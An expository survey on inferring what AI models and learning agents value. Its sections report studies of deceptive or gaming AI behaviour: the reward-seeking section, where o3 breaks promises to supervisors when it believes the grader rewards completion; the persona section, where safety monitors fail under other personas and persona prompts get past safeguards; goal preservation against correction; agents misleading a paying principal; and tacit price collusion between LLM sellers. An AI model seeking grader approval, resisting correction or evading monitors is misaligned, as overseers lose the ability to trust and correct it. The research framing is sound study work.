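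The choices were also hypothetical, unlike those in *AI Revealed Preferences*, so the gaps don't show that a model would abandon its principles when its choice had consequences.

Even a real change of answer between scenarios need not be a contradiction. In one example, a model is asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It is then asked whether a driverless car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit one other person or, in another version, two. A model that chooses to swerve only when one person would be hit may have a threshold, like the doctor who treats at 20% but not at 10%.

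## Tracking preferences that change with persona, context and training

A threshold lets an agent decide differently in two cases without changing what it cares about, but other changes in behaviour go deeper. Suppose a language model that books travel mostly chose trains in March and mostly chose flights in April. There are at least three possible explanations:

- New circumstances. A rail strike doubled the journey times in April. The model still weighs price against time as before, so one utility function, u(x), covers both months.
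- New context. In April, the prompt told the model that it was assisting busy executives. Its utilities depend on the prompt c as well as the outcome, so they have the form u(x, c).
- A changed function. The developer retrained the model at the end of March, and the model now has different utilities even under the same prompt.

An experiment can distinguish between these explanations, although the booking records can't. If the model goes back to trains when an experimenter offers it the March timetable, the strike explains the switch. If it goes back only when the experimenter also restores the March prompt, the context made the difference. If it still books flights with both restored, its utility function has changed. A developer can save every version of a model and rerun it, whereas economists can't return a person to the state they were in last March.

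Whether a change counts as new circumstances or new context depends partly on how one describes the outcomes. One could treat "a flight for an executive" and "a flight for a student" as different outcomes, just as taking the last apple was a different option for Erna. A single function would then cover both prompts, but it would be useful only if it also predicted the model's choices under untested prompts.

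Ignoring a change can produce a utility function that describes no version of the agent. Suppose the model's Bradley–Terry utilities before and after retraining were:

| | Train | Coach | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 3 | 4 |

An analyst who pools equal amounts of data from both months will find that the model chose the coach over the train 61% of the time, and the coach over the flight 61% of the time. The best single fit therefore ranks the coach first, although the March model preferred trains and the April model preferred flights. More data won't correct this. Fitting each month separately will, provided that the analyst knows when the change happened. (If the ranking varies even with the version and the prompt held fixed, the model may be using several orderings.)

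### Reversals that a formula predicts

Some changes follow a rule that an analyst can write down in advance. Under hyperbolic discounting, the present value V of an amount A that arrives after a delay t is:

V = A / (1 + kt)

The constant k sets how impatient the agent is. If k is 1 per month, an agent that can have 100 now or 150 in a month will take the 100, because the 150 is worth only 75 to it. Adding the same delay to both payments reverses the choice:

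| Delay before the earlier payment | Value of 100 | Value of 150 one month later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 |
| One month | 50 | 50 |
| Six months | 14.3 | 18.8 |

In January, this agent prefers a payment of 150 in August to one of 100 in July. When July comes, it prefers the 100. A dealer could charge it a small fee in January to swap the July payment for the August one, and another in July to swap back. An agent that foresaw this might refuse the first trade or lock the money away until August.

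Exponential discounting, the kind used in inverse reinforcement learning, never causes such reversals, because delaying both payments by six months shrinks their values by the same proportion. An analyst who assumes it when studying a hyperbolic agent will get inconsistent estimates of the monthly discount factor. If k = 1, the agent's choices imply a factor of 1/2 for the first month but 7/8 for the month after a six-month wait.

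Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted how GPT-4o weighed money now against money later, while an exponential curve fitted poorly. People's choices often show the same pattern. A hyperbolic curve predicts that a preference between two payments can reverse as they get closer, but this one was fitted to answers to prompts with different dates, not to choices made as time passed, so no one observed a reversal. An agent that manages a user's savings for a year could be tested more directly by asking it about the same two payments in January and again in July.

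### A value signal that follows the persona

Personas provide the clearest examples of utilities that depend on context. Earlier tests showed that a linear probe could predict the task preferences of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B from their activations. Gilg and colleagues also tested how that probe responded when a prompt gave the model a different persona.

They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000 and tested it on 1,000 more. The tasks included real users' requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The probe's weights form a direction in the model's activations, which the researchers call the preference vector. The probe did more than recognise topics that the model liked. When they left one of 14 topics out of training and tested the probe on that topic, its predictions still correlated with the model's utilities at about 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

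For the main test, they paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic. For each task, they added a response that carried it out to the conversation and recorded the probe's score, first with Gemma's default Assistant persona and then with a prompt that made it "evil". They did the same with a probe on a text encoder, a separate model that represents a text's content but makes no choices. Each figure is the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

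| | Assistant persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's preference vector rated harmful tasks lower under the Assistant persona and higher under the evil one. The encoder's score kept its sign but moved most of the way to zero, so the content of the conversation may account for part of the shift. In another test, where a prompt ordered the model to lie, the encoder's score changed sign. The comparison with the encoder supports the view that the vector follows the model's current evaluation, but a change of sign alone would not establish this.

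The vector also tracked narrower changes. When a prompt told the model that it loved or hated cheese, the probe predicted the resulting shifts in the model's choices among cheese-related tasks with a correlation of about 0.95.

Gilg and colleagues then asked whether different personas share a value signal. When they applied the Assistant's probe to activations under the evil persona, it predicted that persona's choices with a correlation of +0.24. A probe that measured only what the Assistant liked should have done slightly worse than chance, because the two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. The researchers repeated this for all 42 ways of training a probe on one of seven personas and testing it on another, and each time the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

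How much the personas share is less certain. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gilg and colleagues describe the representation as "largely shared", but in the full paper they claim only that some preference information transfers. The weaker wording fits the evil persona better, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in its utilities.

Steering gave stronger results. The researchers added the Assistant's preference vector to one task and subtracted it from the other while Gemma played each of six other personas. On average, the chance that Gemma chose the task with the added vector rose from about 5% at the most negative setting to about 95% at the most positive. In open-ended conversations, adding the vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it did not make the Assistant measurably more evil.

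The vector plausibly represents something like "good by the standards of the current persona". It might instead represent obedience to the persona prompt, but steering could also make the model pick a task that the prompt opposed, which is evidence against this. Under either interpretation, a safety monitor trained on the default persona could fail under another persona, because the same activation would accompany different behaviour.

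### Drift during a conversation

A model's persona can also shift when nobody has asked it to play a character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Prompt the model to play each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and have it answer 240 questions.
2. Average the model's activations over its answers in each role.
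3. Do the same for the model's default behaviour.
4. Subtract the average over all the roles from the default average. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which a higher position means that the model is closer to its default persona.

Other language models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. The models being tested stayed near their default persona when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

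This drift seems to be mostly a response to context. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A distressed message moves the model away, and a request for a checklist should move it back. This evidence is indirect because each message also depends on the conversation before it. Inserting the same coding question at different points in a therapy conversation would show more directly whether earlier turns have a lasting effect.

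The axis measures how much a model resembles its default persona, the Assistant, not what it prefers. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. The correlation between a model's position on the axis in one turn and the rate of harmful answers in the next was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. To test whether preferences also drift, researchers could copy a conversation every few turns and have each copy make the same set of pairwise choices.

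Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift. At several layers of the network, they replaced the model's activations h with:

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2 units of v and returns it to 5. If the model is at 6, nothing changes. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used personas to get around a model's safeguards, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using the same prompts and tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

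### Reinforcement learning and the wish to please a grader

Training changes a model's weights, so it is the most likely source of lasting changes in what the model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such change in OpenAI's o3 by comparing versions saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

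They wanted to know whether the model had come to seek reward, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which is earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat-racing program that hacks its reward by spinning in circles to collect points. The program cannot seek reward because it has no concept of it. A reward-seeking model may also behave well as long as it thinks the grader would catch any cheating, so its ordinary behaviour won't reveal whether it seeks reward.

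Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by changing what the model believed:

1. Write one set of documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another set in which the preferences are the other way round.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies hold opposite beliefs.
3. Give both copies coding tasks that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
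4. Compare how often they break it.

They used training because a model that read these claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies at each stage started with the same weights, so the gap between them shows how a change in belief affects a model's choices. The same documents produced a larger response at the late stage than at the early one, as one would expect if the later model had a stronger preference for the grader's approval.

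A further experiment makes it less likely that the later model had simply learned more from the documents. The researchers taught models that different parties favoured different coding styles, such as double quotation marks, and tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader, the models' responses changed comparatively little or not at all.

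Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Because Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, this finding does not contradict the o3 result, but it does limit how far that result extends.

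### How a trait can spread without being rewarded

Nobody had to reward an interest in graders for it to spread through training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait. An update multiplies that answer's probability by w, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average of w is w̄.

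Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Those answers earn the reward 60% of the time, and the others earn it 50% of the time. If an update multiplies the probability of rewarded answers by 1.1 and leaves the others unchanged, w averages 1.06 with the trait and 1.05 without it. The equation then gives an increase of 0.15 percentage points in the trait's share. If the success rates stay the same, 500 such updates raise that share from 20% to about 97%. In a simulation with a fixed list of possible answers, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirmed that traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and less common when the correlation was negative.

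Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates over 10 environments, about 100 updates can reinforce a habit that helps in only one of them. With 100 environments, only about 10 can. All 1,000 updates can reinforce a strategy that helps in every environment, however many there are. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough.

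This would mean that varied training has drawbacks as well as benefits. Moving the coin around taught the CoinRun agents to pursue it, but if the grader always rewards getting the coin, more levels can't distinguish the goal "get the coin" from "do whatever the grader rewards". Højmark and colleagues make this point about language models, arguing that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader does nothing that training would penalise.

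### Differences between releases and languages

Developers also need to know whether a new release differs from the last one in ordinary use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 using 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages. All the conversations involved subjective tasks, such as giving advice on a new job.

Claude labelled which of 339 values were present in each conversation. Anthropic then looked for values that tended to occur together and reduced them to four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. The last runs from admitting uncertainty to producing a polished, confident answer. The comparison adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

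Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Opus 4.6 towards deference by 0.09. If conversations are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time. A user might not notice this difference in a single conversation, but it is a real change across millions of them. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values, so two releases could also differ in ways this comparison doesn't measure.

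The models also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of how good it is.

Since the same model produced both answers, the difference depends on context and is not a change over time. It might come from uneven training data, or from the model following each language's conventions. Some of it could also come from the labelling, if Claude counts the polite phrases that a language requires as warmth. A difference in expressed values also doesn't establish a difference in preferences, because a model can encourage someone warmly in Arabic and still give the plan the same rank among ten others as it would in English. Asking for that ranking in both languages would test whether the difference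 extends to the model's judgments.

### Whose preferences count after a change

When earlier and later versions of a model have different preferences, anyone who wants to respect the model's preferences has to choose between them. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. Because he expects to lose his ideals with age, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to do so, even if he later begs her to.

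Standard decision theory judges a choice by the chooser's current values, because an agent can act only on the values it has. By this rule, the young man is right to bind his older self, but the older man could use the same argument when he is choosing. The rule also gives any agent a reason to protect its current goals from correction, a behaviour that AI developers especially fear.

One reason to side with the later self is that it has experience the earlier self lacked. Parents, for example, know what having children is like, which they didn't when they were deciding whether to have them. But siding with the later self would also justify successful brainwashing, since the victim approves of the result.

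One could instead judge each period by the preferences held at the time and add up the results. This treats every version of the agent alike, but a developer could raise the total by making the agent easier to please, for example by training it to love whatever work it was going to get anyway.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. With equal weights, the utilities of the travel model's March and April versions average 2 for the train, 3 for the coach and 2 for the flight, so the coach has the highest average. This misdescribes the model, since neither version would choose the coach, but the coach could still be a fair compromise between them.

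Averaging utilities requires a common scale, however, and two versions of a model lack one, just as two travellers do. If the utilities came from choices between lotteries, multiplying April's by four would leave its preferences unchanged, but the flight would now have the higher average, 8 to the coach's 7.5.

A more cautious rule allows a departure from the default only if every version accepts it. If the default is the train, the March model rejects both alternatives and nothing changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines eight possible objectives for an AI system that can influence its users' changing preferences. It finds that each could either encourage undesirable influence over users or make the system too cautious to be very useful.

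Many people would respect a change of mind more if it followed reflection than if it followed manipulation. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its first preferences came from training just as much as its later ones did, so the earlier version isn't an original, undisturbed self.

Personas make the choice harder still, because the same weights can hold several sets of preferences at once. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set independent of persona, which might have settled the choice, but found no clear evidence of one. Weighting each persona by how often it appears wouldn't be neutral, because users could then change the preferences attributed to the model by prompting it differently.

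## Inferring the payoffs of agents that learn by repeated play

An agent's behaviour can also change while its preferences stay the same, because it is still learning how to get what it wants. If it competes with other agents, they may be learning too, and the payoff from each of its actions depends on what they do. If an advertiser lowers its bid, an observer who sees only the bid can't tell whether clicks have become less valuable to the advertiser, a rival has left the auction, or the advertiser is experimenting.

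Economists usually simplify the problem by assuming that everyone has finished learning. Computer scientists' early methods for predicting other agents similarly assumed that those agents' behaviour was fixed, while more recent methods allow for some adaptation (Albrecht and Stone, 2018, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*).

### Nash equilibrium and regret

Suppose two coffee carts each choose every morning between a station with 100 customers and a park with 60. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. The table shows how many customers the first cart gets.

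| First cart's choice | Second cart at the station | Second cart at the park |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 50 | 100 |
| Park | 60 | 30 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Having one cart in each place is an equilibrium because either cart would lose customers by moving. The cart at the park would drop from 60 customers to 50, and the cart at the station would drop from 100 to 30. Either cart could be the one at the station, so there is more than one equilibrium.

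Now suppose the carts are still learning. The first cart spends five days at the station, three at the park, and two more at the station. The second cart spends six days at the station and then four at the park, so both are at the park on days 7 and 8. An analyst who assumed equilibrium would wrongly conclude that the first cart would rather share the park than have the station to itself.

Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned from the best single action, given what the others did. The first cart served 570 customers over the ten days. It would have served 480 by always going to the park and 700 by always going to the station, so its regret is 130, or 13 a day. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero (or below it) as play continues. Many simple algorithms achieve this without knowing anything about the other agents' payoffs, even if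 play never settles into an equilibrium.

### What an advertiser's bids reveal about its values

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) showed how to infer payoffs by assuming only that agents have low regret. They studied search advertising, where each search triggers an auction for the advertising slots on the results page. An advertiser bids an amount per click and, when someone clicks, pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. They considered it unrealistic to assume an equilibrium because rivals and search traffic change constantly in these auctions.

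The unknown is v, the value of a click to the advertiser, whose utility is v times its clicks minus its payments. For any alternative bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the change in its average clicks if it had always bid b′ while everyone else bid as they did. Let ΔC(b′) be the change in its average cost. The advertiser's average regret is at most ε if, for every b′:

v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

In other words, no fixed bid would have brought extra clicks worth more than their extra cost plus ε. Nekipelov and colleagues use the term "rationalizable set" for the pairs of v and ε that satisfy all these inequalities. Computing it requires data on everyone's bids, which the auction platform has.

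Suppose the platform calculates the following for one advertiser:

| Bids | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, varying bids | 100 | $100 |
| A fixed higher bid | 120 | $140 |
| A fixed lower bid | 70 | $55 |

With no regret, the higher bid implies that 20v is at most 40, and the lower bid implies that 30v is at least 45, so a click is worth between $1.50 and $2. If the advertiser's regret may be up to $6 a day, the range widens to between $1.30 and $2.30.

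Sometimes no value of v is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid would have cost only $120, the two conditions would require v to be at most $1 and at least $1.50. The smallest regret that allows both conditions to hold is $6 a day, with v at $1.30.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. Nekipelov and colleagues proved that, as the number of auctions grows, the error in the estimated set shrinks almost as fast as the error in an earlier method that assumed equilibrium. But the result is a range of values instead of a single one. Assuming equilibrium doesn't always give a single answer either. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) assumes approximate equilibrium and still estimates a set of possible payoffs.

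Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The nine accounts they chose belonged to advertisers in one industry and changed their bids often, in some cases several times an hour. Each account had many listings, which are individual ads with their own bids. For each listing, the researchers picked the value of v that gave the least regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

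In each account, the smallest possible regret was almost zero for about 30% of listings, which suggests that their bids had settled. For the other 70%, it was spread fairly evenly between 0% and 40%. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value per click. Bidding below one's value can make sense in these auctions because a lower slot may bring fewer clicks at a much better price.

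The 60% figure depends on choosing the value with the least regret, which may not be the true one. In the example where the higher bid cost $120, the advertiser might really value a click at $2 and have a regret of $20 a day because it is still learning, and its bids can't rule this out. The spread of regret also suggests that the low-regret assumption fits most listings only loosely, although the method has the advantage of revealing this.

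Budgets also complicate inference, because an advertiser that buys few clicks after reaching its spending limit will appear to value clicks less than it does. Many advertisers now use automated bidding agents with a budget or a target return. In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) proved that no efficient method can guarantee low regret for all such bidders at once, unless some problems widely believed to be hard have fast solutions. This holds even if the platform coordinates the bids.

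Their proof concerns the worst case, so in some markets all bidders may still have low regret. But in simulations with only three bidders, common bidding algorithms cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. Yang and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, large swings in how an agent scales its bids imply high regret, so an analyst could treat them as a warning that the low-regret assumption is unsafe.

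### Paying agents to reveal their payoffs

Observation alone may not determine an agent's payoffs, however long it continues. An agent that gets 0.9 from action A and 0.1 from action B will learn to play A and stick to it, and so will an agent that gets 0.51 from A and 0.5 from B. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the observer, called the principal, add payments to the agents' utilities and send them signals. The principal sees what the agents play but initially knows only that their payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

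For example, an agent might prefer A to B by 0.37 and respond to payments immediately. To find this gap, the principal pays the agent for playing B. At a payment of 0.5 the agent switches to B, so the gap is below 0.5. At 0.25 it goes back to A, so the gap is above 0.25. At 0.375 it switches to B again, so the gap is between 0.25 and 0.375. Each step halves the range, so after seven steps the range is 1/128 wide and the principal knows the gap to within 0.01.

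A no-regret learner can make this search fail because past payoffs still influence its choices. After 1,000 rounds with a payment of 0.5, B has earned 130 more than A would have. If the principal then lowers the payment to 0.25, A earns 0.12 more per round than B but needs about 1,083 rounds to catch up. A learner that chooses the action with the higher total payoff will keep playing B until then. It will have no regret, because B is still the best single action over the whole period, but the principal will wrongly conclude that the gap is below 0.25.

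One solution is to send a new signal whenever the payment changes. The signal is only a label, but Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent has low regret over each signal's rounds considered separately. Totals accumulated under earlier payments then no longer matter, and the halving method works again.

For a single agent, their main method needs no signals. The principal starts by paying 1 for every action and changes the payments slightly after each round:

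p(next) = Π( p − ηx )

Here p lists the payments, x lists the probabilities with which the agent played each action, and η is a small step size. Π adjusts the payments so that each stays between 0 and 2 and their average stays at 1. If the agent plays A, the payment for A falls a little and the payment for B rises by the same amount.

Over many rounds, the average payments come close to making both actions equally attractive. With a gap of 0.37, they are about 0.815 for A and 1.185 for B, a difference equal to the gap. This works because the payments in effect create a zero-sum game, in which the principal tries to minimise the agent's utility plus payment and the agent tries to maximise it. When no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so the principal does not have to assume that the original game had reached one.

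When there are several agents, the principal studies one at a time and holds the others' actions fixed. To do this, it sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays that agent 2 for playing it, which is more than any other action could be worth. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions.

The method works for any no-regret algorithm whose total regret after T rounds is at most C√T for some constant C. The number of rounds needed to learn all the payoffs to within ε is a polynomial in C and the number of action combinations, divided by ε². The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024. Zhang and colleagues proved that any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. If C is 1 and ε is 0.01, the minimum is 2,500 rounds, compared with seven for an agent that responds immediately.

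Some payoffs remain hidden even then. Suppose the first coffee cart gained the equivalent of 1,000 customers whenever the second went to the park. The first cart would get this bonus wherever it went, so its choices would not change. Payments can therefore reveal what an agent gains by changing its own action, which is enough to predict or steer its play, but they cannot reveal how much it cares about what the others do. Choosing the best outcome for the agents would require knowing both.

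The guarantee also assumes that a payment of 0.1 adds exactly 0.1 to the agent's utility. If payments add only half their amount, offsetting a gap of 0.37 takes a payment of 0.74, and the principal will estimate the gap at twice its real size. For language models, which have no clear use for money, the experimenter would first have to find something that works as a payment and measure how much it adds to the model's utility.

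Finally, the agent must not try to mislead the principal. An agent with a gap of 0.37 could refuse to play B for a payment of 0.5, forgoing 0.13 per round. The principal would then overestimate the gap and might offer more in later dealings. The proof excludes this behaviour because such an agent would have high regret, but a seller's agent has good reason to do this if it knows that a buyer's agent is testing it.

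### Whether language models have low regret

Early evidence on whether language models behave as no-regret learners was mixed. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models including GPT-4 on repeated decisions and games. After each round, they told the model the gain or loss every action would have produced, and asked for its probability of playing each action next. In most cases, including randomly generated games with three and four players, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it should for a no-regret learner.

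GPT-4 failed to keep its regret low when the losses depended on its own choices. In one test, the researchers imposed a loss of 10 on whichever of two actions it had made more likely and no loss on the other. An agent that puts all its probability on one action each round loses 10 every round, while always playing the better of the two actions would have lost at most 5 per round on average. An agent could keep its regret low by giving the two actions nearly equal probabilities and alternating which one it slightly favours. The payment method of Zhang and colleagues also makes whatever the agent has just played less attractive, though much more gradually, so this failure is a reason to test a model before relying on the method.

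Newer models have done well against standard learning algorithms in a simulated market, but the results don't show whether they have low regret. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), eleven models sold to 24 customers with hidden tastes. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976, compared with $1,426 for a standard algorithm that used only whether it had won each sale. Opus earned less than a third of the maximum possible with hindsight, but that maximum allows a different perfect offer for each customer in each round, which is a much stricter standard than the best single action. Performance also depended heavily on the settings. GPT-5.4 earned $266 without reasoning and $1,936 with high reasoning effort.

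The way a developer sets up a model can change whether it tries to influence its rivals. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one setup, models received all past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every period. Two such models kept prices well above cost when they competed. In another setup, models received only a summary of their own results and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 periods. Competition between these models drove prices down towards cost.

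Models in the first setup sometimes passed up a profitable price cut, and the reason given in their written plans was often that the cut would lead the rival to charge less later. Such reasons may not reflect how a model decides, but the behaviour fits them. For the second setup, Bichler and colleagues built a simple algorithm that closely reproduced the models' pricing. This algorithm is not a no-regret learner, because some sequences of rival prices make its regret grow in proportion to time.

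A seller that avoids price cuts for strategic reasons can badly mislead anyone who infers payoffs from regret. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of $1 per item, charge $3, and split 100 customers. Each earns $100 per period. If one had charged $2.99 while the other stayed at $3, it would have earned $199. An analyst who assumes that the seller has no regret must find a cost c at which this cut would not have paid:

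50 × (3 − c) ≥ 100 × (2.99 − c)

This requires c to be at least $2.98. The analyst would conclude that the seller makes at most two cents per item, when it actually makes $2. The mistake comes from assuming that the rival would have kept its price at $3, when it would probably have responded to the cut.

Better reasoning may not fix this. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning models can reach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games without special training if they update their beliefs well and learn to respond to those beliefs. But in some equilibria of a repeated game, sellers keep prices high because each expects a price war if it cuts its own. Agents in such an equilibrium are acting sensibly but still have high regret compared with the best fixed price.

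Researchers could test the payment method on language models by giving a model a known table of payoffs to maximise. If the method recovered the table under several prompts and ways of presenting the history, they would have some reason to trust it when the payoffs are unknown.

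## Inferring what language models value from social dilemmas

An agent's regret is informative only after many rounds, but a language model may interact with a partner only a few times. To infer the model's values from so few choices, an analyst has to assume something about how it plans. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts do this with their Preference-Behavior Model in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They study three social dilemmas, which are games where choices that benefit one player can leave the group worse off.

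### One low contribution, several explanations

Suppose a language model and a partner play a two-round game. In each round, each player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared fund. Every token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. In the second round, the partner contributes the same amount as the model did in the first.

| Effect of contributing one token in round 1 | Model's payoff | Partner's payoff |
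|---|---|---|
| Round 1, when the model contributes | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Round 2, when the partner copies it | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Even a selfish model should therefore contribute in the first round. A model that contributes nothing may be selfish and have considered only the current round, or it may have planned ahead but wrongly expected its partner to keep its own tokens whatever happened. The second round is more revealing because it is the last. A selfish model would then keep everything, while one that cared equally about both players would contribute, since each token contributed lowers its own payoff by 0.4 and raises its partner's by 0.8.

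### From values to a single choice

Abels and colleagues assume that a model values the outcome of a game as follows:

U = [ m((1 − a)X + aY) − g|X − Y| + eE ] / 10

X is the model's own total payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental outcome, such as the change in a shared stock. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff. A selfish model has an a of 0, and one that weights both players' payoffs equally has an a of 1/2. A gap between the two payoffs lowers the model's utility if g is positive and raises it if g is negative. The weight on the environment is e. Dividing by 10 expresses utility in units of one round's tokens.

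The researchers require m + |g| + e to equal 1, because doubling both the weights and the noise would predict the same choices. Only the ratios between the weights matter. If e is 2/3 and m is 1/3, a model acting for itself would give up two tokens for one environmental unit.

Five more parameters describe how the model may fall short of maximising this utility:

- Discounting (δ) is the discount factor per round. In the example, a selfish model contributes in round 1 only if δ is above 1/2, because it gives up 0.4 now to get 0.8 later.
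- One-step planning (ω) is the share of decisions in which the model ignores later rounds completely.
- Precision (β) is the reliability parameter from Boltzmann rationality.
- Repetition (b) is a bonus for the action the model took in the previous round, or a penalty if b is negative.
- Lapses (ℓ) are the share of decisions in which the model picks at random from the 11 possible actions, 0 to 10.

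The probability of an action x is then:

P(x) = (1 − ℓ) × [ (1 − ω) × P_full(x) + ω × P_one(x) ] + ℓ/11

P_full is the probability of choosing x when the model considers every remaining round, and P_one is the probability when it considers only the current one. Both already include the effects of precision and repetition.

Suppose one candidate set of parameters has ω = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.11, and gives a contribution of four tokens a probability of 0.4 with full planning and 0.05 with one-step planning. The total probability of that contribution is 0.89 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05) + 0.01, or about 0.3. If the model contributes four tokens, this choice multiplies the candidate's likelihood (the probability it gives to all the observed choices together) by 0.3. If another candidate gives the same choice a probability of 0.1, the choice favours the first candidate by three to one. Five such choices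 would favour it by 243 to one.

The researchers estimate preferences and errors together because fixing one first can distort the estimate of the other. In the example, a token contributed in round 1 eventually adds 0.4 to both payoffs, so a perfect planner would contribute regardless of the value of a. An analyst who assumed perfect planning would have to explain a refusal in some other way, perhaps by inferring concern for the environment if contributions caused pollution. With joint estimation, the analyst could still attribute the refusal to short planning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any such method must rely on assumptions, and this one assumes that all errors take these five forms.

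### Three games with known partners

The first game, the public goods game, works like the example, except that the returns vary and contributions can help or harm the environment.

In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose some or all of the tokens they keep if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 5, and the players have a 90% chance of losing everything if they miss the threshold. A selfish model should contribute 5 and keep 5 for certain, because contributing nothing would leave it with 1 token on average.

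In the common-pool resource dilemma, players extract from a shared stock. Each unit of effort earns less as the players' total effort rises, and the stock collapses permanently if they run it down too far. For example, if a partner puts in 6 units of effort and a model that puts in x units earns 10 + 0.2x(12 − x) tokens that round, the model earns 17.2 tokens with an effort of 6 but only 14 with the maximum of 10. Restraint in this game therefore doesn't prove that a model cares about its partner or the environment.

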